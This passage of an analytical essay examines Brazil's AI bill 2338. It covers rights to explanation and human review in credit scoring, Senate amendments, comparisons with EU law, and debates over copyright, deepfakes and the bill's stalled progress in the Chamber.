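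If the answer shows that her address counted heavily against her, she can argue that the system ignored her individual circumstances, and send her payslips as evidence. She can also argue that the address is a seemingly neutral criterion that puts a group at a disadvantage. This second argument is harder to win, because Article 12 permits distinctions with a demonstrated, reasonable and legitimate justification, and the bank will point to the default rate in her district. The bill leaves open whether an accurate statistic is enough justification, so a court would have to decide.

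She can ask for a person to review the refusal. If the bank doesn't resolve her complaint, she can go to the authority or to court. To get compensation, she would have to show damage, but not that the bank was at fault.

Article 20 of the LGPD, the data protection law, would give her less on its own:

| | LGPD, Article 20 alone | Bill 2338 as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Those a computer makes alone | Also predictions and recommendations that staff follow |
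| Explanation | Criteria and procedures, without trade secrets | Also the main factors, the data and their source, and how to contest |
| Review | Another program may do it | By a human, unless demonstrably impossible |
| Work before the decision | None | Risk classification, tests, records and impact assessment |

The first difference may matter most in practice. Under the LGPD, a bank could try to avoid Article 20 by having an employee approve every score, but this would make no difference under the bill.

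### Objections to the draft

Before there was a draft, many speakers worried about the burden on business. The computer scientist Virgílio Almeida pointed out that other governments were moving slowly and was worried by Brazil's pace, according to Senado Federal's *Comissão de Juristas responsável por subsidiar elaboração de substitutivo sobre inteligência artificial* (2022). Crisleine Yamaji, of the banking federation Febraban, feared that a broad definition of AI would create uncertainty about software banks had used for years.

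The commission argued that rights and innovation do not conflict, because clear rules make investment safer. The draft allows the authority to set lighter conditions for small firms and start-ups and to approve supervised trials of new products. It also lets research bodies mine copyrighted works for data under certain conditions. Bioni told the senators that innovation is a marathon, not a 100-metre sprint, and that people will not adopt a technology they do not trust.

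Mendes answered with the example of a spam filter, whose supplier would have few duties. The supplier would still have to classify the filter, keep a record and set up basic governance, and would be presumed at fault if it caused damage. This is trivial for a large company but would be a noticeable burden for a firm of three people. Sombra admitted that Brazilian start-ups did not yet know much about how the bill might affect them.

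Juliano Maranhão, also a member of the commission, said at the same hearing that neither Bill 2338 nor the Chamber's bill removed the real obstacles to investment. Training a large general-purpose model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and he wanted Brazil to build such models, not just use them. He proposed easier public procurement, public funding for computing power, and fewer limits on cooperation between universities and industry. The commission had considered such rules but left them out.

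Mendes also mentioned generative AI at the hearing, mainly because of errors and disinformation in the coming municipal elections. The bill did little about either problem. Its only mention of general-purpose systems required suppliers to include the intended uses in their risk assessment.

Others thought the draft owed too much to Europe. Its bans and high-risk list resemble those in the European Commission's proposal, and its liability rules follow the pattern of a European Parliament proposal mentioned at the hearings. Fabro Steibel, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, recommended the European structure in April 2022, but said that Brazil would have to adapt the contents completely, because a use that is dangerous in Europe may not be in Brazil, and vice versa. He gave police facial recognition as an example, because of Brazil's racism, and suggested farming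 as an industry where the law might encourage AI.

The final report denies that the draft is a "legal transplant". The best evidence for this is the draft's definition of indirect discrimination, which comes from the Inter-American Convention against Racism, a treaty with constitutional rank in Brazil. Bioni, however, saw agreement with the rest of the world as an advantage, as it had been for the LGPD. The two positions are compatible because the draft borrowed its risk categories from abroad but took much of its law on discrimination from sources closer to Brazil.

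The commission itself had no Black or Indigenous members, as the digital rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede pointed out. Figueira and colleagues say that the hearings were more diverse and that the session of 12 May 2022 was a turning point. At that session, the legal scholar Silvio Almeida asked senators' advisers to imagine an AI system that selects university students. If it rewards what white private schools teach, it will disadvantage Black applicants from state schools without using their race. Figueira and colleagues direct most of their criticism at the Chamber's bill, and they welcome the commission's recognition of structural inequality. Garrote had also helped Bioni's group with research.

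The draft bans indirect discrimination, provides for bias tests and requires diverse development teams. Article 21 also forbids public bodies from processing data on race when they use biometric systems, unless a law expressly allows it. This is presumably meant to stop the police from sorting people by skin colour but, as in credit scoring, a lack of data on race makes bias harder to detect.

The last objection is that an explanation may not lead to any remedy. Azevedo, Buarque and Pereira (2023), in a technical note for the same coalition, support the bill but find a gap in Article 7. The article gives people a right to information before they contract or use a system, but a loan applicant does neither, because the bank uses the system. They propose extending this right to anyone whose data a system processes, and adding a right to any information that people need to exercise their rights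 or obtain compensation.

These changes would help the refused applicant make her case, but she would still have to make it herself. The bill sets a deadline for the explanation but not for the review, although the authority could add one by regulation. The reviewer would also be free to refuse her again after reading her payslips.

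## Her defence of the bill and her comparison with Europe since 2023

In December 2023, Mendes presented the bill as similar to the EU AI Act but with stronger rights for people. By July 2025, after the Senate had rewritten it, she was defending it as a lighter law than Europe's.

### The 2023 essay

Mendes and Beatriz Kira, a law scholar at the University of Sussex, wrote *The road to regulation of artificial intelligence* (2023) less than two weeks after EU negotiators had agreed on the AI Act. They acknowledged that the bill mirrored the European law in many respects. Both texts drew on the OECD's definition of AI, increased companies' duties with the risk, and had similar lists of high-risk uses and bans. In their view, the bill differed by giving Brazilians rights they could enforce before a regulator or a court, which was also why it had its own rules on liability.

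They were responding in part to Senator Marcos Pontes, who had just proposed a replacement text that, by their account, removed the chapters on rights, governance and impact assessment. They called the assessments the foundation of any risk-based approach. Their removal should worry even someone who cares little about individual rights, since a law can hardly set duties by risk if nobody has to assess how risky a system is.

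Mendes and Kira also hoped that the Senate's rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, would expand the commission's bill with rules on generative AI, a more detailed classification of risks and an explanation of how people could exercise their rights. They were worried about social media too. The EU had left recommendation systems off its high-risk list because the Digital Services Act already covered them, but Brazil had no such law and its bill on platforms had stalled.

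### What the Senate kept and cut

The Senate passed Gomes's text instead of Pontes's on 10 December 2024. It did so by a symbolic vote, which leaves no record of individual votes, though three senators declared their opposition, according to Congresso em Foco. Brasil de Fato reported that Gomes had removed some passages the week before as part of a deal between government and opposition, who disagreed about the rules on disinformation.

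The chapters that Pontes wanted to delete survived, but the one on rights became narrower. In the text now before Brazil's National Congress, anyone affected by an AI system has the right to know that it is automated, to data protection and to the correction of unlawful bias (Article 5). Only people affected by a high-risk system can demand an explanation, contest the result or ask for human review (Article 6). The 15-day deadline for explanations has become a "reasonable" period, which the ANPD would define.

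The limit on explanations corrects an excess in the commission's draft, but the limit on the right to contest is a loss because it excludes people seriously harmed by uses that lawmakers did not think to list.

Credit scoring is now one of those unlisted uses. The 2023 bill named it as high-risk, but the Senate's Article 14 lists 12 uses instead of 14 and leaves it out. Mendes had spent years writing about borrowers like the woman with a good salary and an address in a poor district. She would have to argue that a loan is an "essential" private service, or wait for regulators to add credit to the list. Otherwise she would have only Article 20 of the LGPD, which does not guarantee human review.

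The list of bans grew and now includes autonomous weapons, systems that help to produce child sexual abuse material, and systems that use people's traits or past behaviour to predict whether they will commit crimes. This last ban is hard to reconcile with Article 14, which treats some profiling to predict offences as merely high-risk. The Senate also banned live facial recognition in public places, but with exceptions that include recapturing fugitives and carrying out arrest warrants. These exceptions could cover cameras that compare passers-by with a list of wanted people, which Brazilian police already use. For anyone persuaded by Mendes's figures on the arrest of Black people, this is probably the worst weakness in the new text.

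The bill no longer contains the commission's liability rules. Consumer cases would fall under the Consumer Code and most others under the Civil Code. A judge would shift the burden of proof to the company if the victim is in a weak position or could not reasonably prove the case (Articles 35 to 37). The refused borrower loses little from this change, because the Consumer Code already makes companies liable for defective services without proof of fault, but a job applicant rejected by a biased hiring program would lose more because the applicant is not a consumer.

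The Senate did much of what Mendes and Kira had asked for on generative AI. Developers of general-purpose and generative systems must assess the risks of those systems (Article 29). If a system could do widespread harm to fundamental rights, the developer must test it before release, record the risks that remain, use only lawfully collected data and publish a summary of the training data (Article 30). Synthetic images, sound and text must carry an identifier (Article 19). Recommendation systems on social media are still not on the high-risk list.

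### Neither Europe nor Texas

By mid-2025 the main criticism of the bill was that it copied Europe and would drive away investment. Bruno Bioni, Mendes and Virgílio Almeida replied that July in *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, published in the newspaper *Folha de S.Paulo*. Bioni had led the commission's group on risk. Almeida, a computer scientist, had worried in 2022 that Brazil was moving too fast, but the article urged it to hurry.

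They argued that criticism of the EU AI Act did not apply to Brazil's bill, which the Senate had rewritten four times. Europe had produced more than 200 pages of detailed rules that could soon be out of date, and had centralised supervision in the Commission's AI Office and in national agencies such as Spain's. Brazil would write fewer rules into the law and rely on regulators it already had. Each would supervise AI in its own sector, with the ANPD coordinating them through the SIA. A panel of scientists and a committee with members from industry, universities and civil society would also take part.

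The Senate's text supports this description of Brazil. Sector regulators would write the specific rules, decide which systems within the 12 uses count as high-risk, and receive the impact assessments, while the ANPD would set general rules and cover industries that have no regulator (Articles 15, 47 and 48). The description of Europe is less fair, because the AI Office directly supervises mainly general-purpose models and the EU AI Act leaves banks' high-risk systems largely to the existing financial supervisors.

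Bioni, Mendes and Almeida said that duties would depend on how someone uses a system. A program that controls irrigation and fertiliser on a farm would need neither explanations nor an impact assessment, but one that decides who gets welfare benefits would face much stricter requirements. This illustrates graded regulation well but does little to show a difference from Europe, since the EU's list is also based on use and includes welfare benefits. The example also depends on the Senate's cuts to the right to an explanation.

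"Texas" in their title stands for attracting technology companies by deregulating. Their Brazilian example is the state of Goiás, whose AI law they criticised for putting the rights of developers and operators ahead of those of affected people. Two chapters of the law are about attracting data centres. These chapters suggest simpler environmental rules but do not clearly guarantee computing power for Brazilian companies or universities. An office under the state government's own secretariat would enforce the law, which they thought left enforcement open to political interference. They warned that if the whole country adopted this model, Brazil would supply data and natural resources and import systems unsuited to its needs.

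They asked the Chamber of Deputies for five improvements:

- "data spaces", through which organisations could share data to train AI;
- a stronger role within the SIA for Cade, the competition authority, against monopolies;
- money for digital literacy and for licences to use copyrighted data;
- support for open AI systems and for projects that serve industrial policy;
- compulsory periodic reviews of Brazil's national AI plan.

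None of these gives a rejected borrower or job applicant any new rights. They are mostly industrial policy, and resemble what Juliano Maranhão told senators in 2023 was missing. The fourth would go further than the Senate, which offered lighter rules for such projects.

The change of emphasis is partly tactical. Mendes had defended the rights because Pontes wanted to delete them, but in 2025 the critics were talking about investment. She and her co-authors still called for an approach firmly based on rights. But they wrote that the Senate had improved the bill, and did not mention that it had narrowed the right to contest and dropped the special liability rules. Mendes and Kira had listed both among the features that set Brazil apart.

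### Whether Europe gives people fewer rights

Mendes and Kira compared the bill only with the AI Act, and the Act's final text narrowed even that gap. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the supervising authority about a breach, though the authority does not have to settle that person's case. Under Article 86, people can ask for an explanation of the main elements of a decision that significantly affects them and of the part a high-risk system played in it.

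Article 22 of the GDPR also lets Europeans contest fully automated decisions based on a contract or consent and demand human intervention. On 7 December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit bureau's score can itself be a fully automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. In 2025 the court added that a company must explain how it actually used the person's data, and that handing over a complicated formula is not enough.

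| | Bill 2338 as introduced | Senate's text | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Any AI system | High-risk systems | Significant decisions based on most listed high-risk systems; also fully automated decisions |
| Right to contest and get human review | Decisions with serious effects | High-risk systems | Fully automated decisions with serious effects |
| Credit scoring | Listed as high-risk | Not listed | Listed as high-risk |
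| Liability | No proof of fault for high-risk systems | Existing consumer and civil law | Product liability and national law |

Whether Brazil or Europe would offer more protection now depends on the case. Suppose a recruiter follows an AI system's ranking and rejects an applicant. Under the Senate's text, the applicant could contest the ranking and ask for a human review. In Europe, she could ask for an explanation, but Article 22 would not help her if the recruiter had genuinely made the decision. She would therefore be better protected in Brazil. The refused borrower is now better protected in Europe, because the law there explicitly covers her case, while her position in Brazil is uncertain.

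### Before or after the fact

Bioni, Mendes and Almeida described the Brazilian model as "ex post" regulation, meaning that it deals with AI once it is in use. They cited Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, on the danger that rigid rules set in advance would make Europe less competitive.

The label fits only part of the Senate's text. Companies no longer have to classify ordinary systems before launch, although doing so counts in their favour (Article 12). Regulators would set much of the detail later and could adjust it. But the developer or user who puts a high-risk system on the market must first complete an impact assessment and then keep it up to date (Articles 25 and 26). The main duties on powerful generative models also apply before release.

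Brazil would require more assessment of the impact on fundamental rights in advance than Europe does. The EU AI Act requires a separate assessment of this kind mainly from public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. The Act also requires developers to manage risks to fundamental rights, so the gap is smaller than it looks. Still, it is odd to call the Brazilian model "ex post" when Mendes had described an advance study of risk as its foundation.

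Making the first classification optional may also weaken the later assessment, because a company that never checks whether its system is high-risk can easily conclude that it doesn't have to do one.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main duties for high-risk systems, which were due to apply from August 2026. They would instead apply from December 2027 at the latest for listed uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The proposed delay supports the argument that detailed advance rules are hard to put into practice. It should also worry supporters of Bill 2338, which would need its own standards and trained regulators.

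### Whether the rules would slow innovation

The best-known example Bioni, Mendes and Almeida give of regulation that helped innovation is Pix, the instant payment system that Brazil's central bank launched in 2020. It came out of cooperation between the central bank and financial institutions in a heavily regulated industry. The three said the bill takes the same approach, with shared rule-making and supervised trials of new products, known as "sandboxes".

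Pix refutes the claim that regulation always prevents innovation. But the central bank built Pix, runs it and made the large banks join. Pix is therefore good evidence for public infrastructure, such as the data spaces they propose, but much weaker evidence that a small company can afford an impact assessment. They also expected the flexible model to reduce costs over time, but did not estimate by how much.

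Businesses have a reasonable complaint about this flexibility. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that a law meant to bring predictability could instead create uncertainty. The Senate's text leaves deadlines, the contents of assessments and the exact list of high-risk systems to later regulations, which several regulators would write, so a company cannot yet tell from the bill what it will have to do.

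The hardest economic objection concerns copyright, which the commission's draft had barely addressed. Article 65, which the Senate added, would make companies pay for protected works they use to train AI. The technology industry warns that this could push training abroad and undermine 23 billion reais of government investment in AI, according to The Rio Times.

Sérgio Branco, of the Institute for Technology and Society in Rio de Janeiro, explained the mechanism at a hearing on 3 August 2026, transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2026). Under the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, authors rely on the law of the country where they seek protection. If a company trains its model in a country that allows free use of lawfully accessible works, a Brazilian author gets nothing and Brazil also loses the development work. Requiring payment for models trained abroad too would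 favour the largest companies, because start-ups may not be able to afford the licences. Branco suggested adjusting payments to company size.

Journalists and artists reply that AI companies are profiting from work they did not pay for. Antônio Paulo da Silva Santos, of the national journalists' federation, told deputies that Brazilian journalism had lost 10,982 formal jobs, or 18%, between 2013 and 2023, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Notas Taquigráficas* (2025). Most of that decade came before today's chatbots, so AI cannot explain much of the loss, but the loss does show that the industry was already weak when they arrived. The licensing fund that Mendes and her co-authors proposed could help small developers pay, but they did not say how large it should be or who would finance it.

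None of this is a reason to oppose explanations or human review. The rights Mendes defended would probably cost a developer little compared with paying for its training data.

### Harms without a decision to contest

Silvana Bahia, co-director of Olabi, a group that works to widen access to technology, raised a different problem at the Senado Federal's August hearing. People now ask AI systems which doctor to see, how to read a law or where to invest, and she wanted lawmakers to discuss who controls the answers. Mendes's informational due process protects people when a system has made or influenced a decision about them, but someone who receives bad medical advice from a chatbot has no such decision to appeal.

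João Brant, the federal government's secretary for digital policy, told the Chamber in September 2025 that the bill's provisions on deepfakes were insufficient, according to Câmara dos Deputados. He proposed a right to protect one's own image, a ban on intimate deepfakes made without consent, and some responsibility for companies whose systems generate criminal deepfakes. He argued that a company running a social network may not know that a video is fraudulent, but a company running a generative system has received the request to make it. Bia Barbosa, of Reporters Without Borders, gave the example of fake videos in which the newsreader William Bonner endorsed candidates for local councils.

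The Senate's identifiers for synthetic content would help viewers who check them. They would do little for the person in the video.

### The bill in the Chamber

The Chamber gave the bill to a special committee, with Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur and Luísa Canziani as chair. Canziani wanted a more technical debate that included developers and business, according to Congresso em Foco (2025). The committee held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025, according to Data Privacy Brasil (2025). Bioni founded Data Privacy Brasil, which also sent the committee proposals.

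Ribeiro's report then took much longer than expected. In June 2026 the Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, ruled out a vote that week because the report was unfinished and he wanted to talk to the Senate first (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*). Any changes by the deputies would send the bill back to the senators. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported that by July Congress had put the vote off until after the October elections. On 3 August the committee was still waiting for the report, and the Chamber appears not to have voted on the bill by early December.

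The Senate's text only authorises the executive to set up the SIA, so the government has sent a companion bill to create it. Without the SIA, the model of cooperating regulators that Mendes defended in 2025 would have no legal body to run it.

Deputies have moved faster on related bills. In early December 2026 they passed one on competition in digital markets, according to Câmara dos Deputados' *Motta comemora aprovação do projeto de lei dos mercados digitais*. The bill was drafted to give Cade more power over large platforms. This is close to the second of the five improvements, but outside the SIA. Motta stressed that the bill forbids any interference in content moderation, so it does not fill the gap in platform regulation that worried Mendes and Kira.

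In June a Chamber committee had also approved a separate consumer rights bill that provides for human review of automated decisions and audits for algorithmic discrimination, according to TeleSíntese's *Comissão aprova PL sobre direitos do consumidor de IA* (2026). If that bill became law, it might give the refused borrower the human review that the Senate's AI bill no longer clearly gives her.
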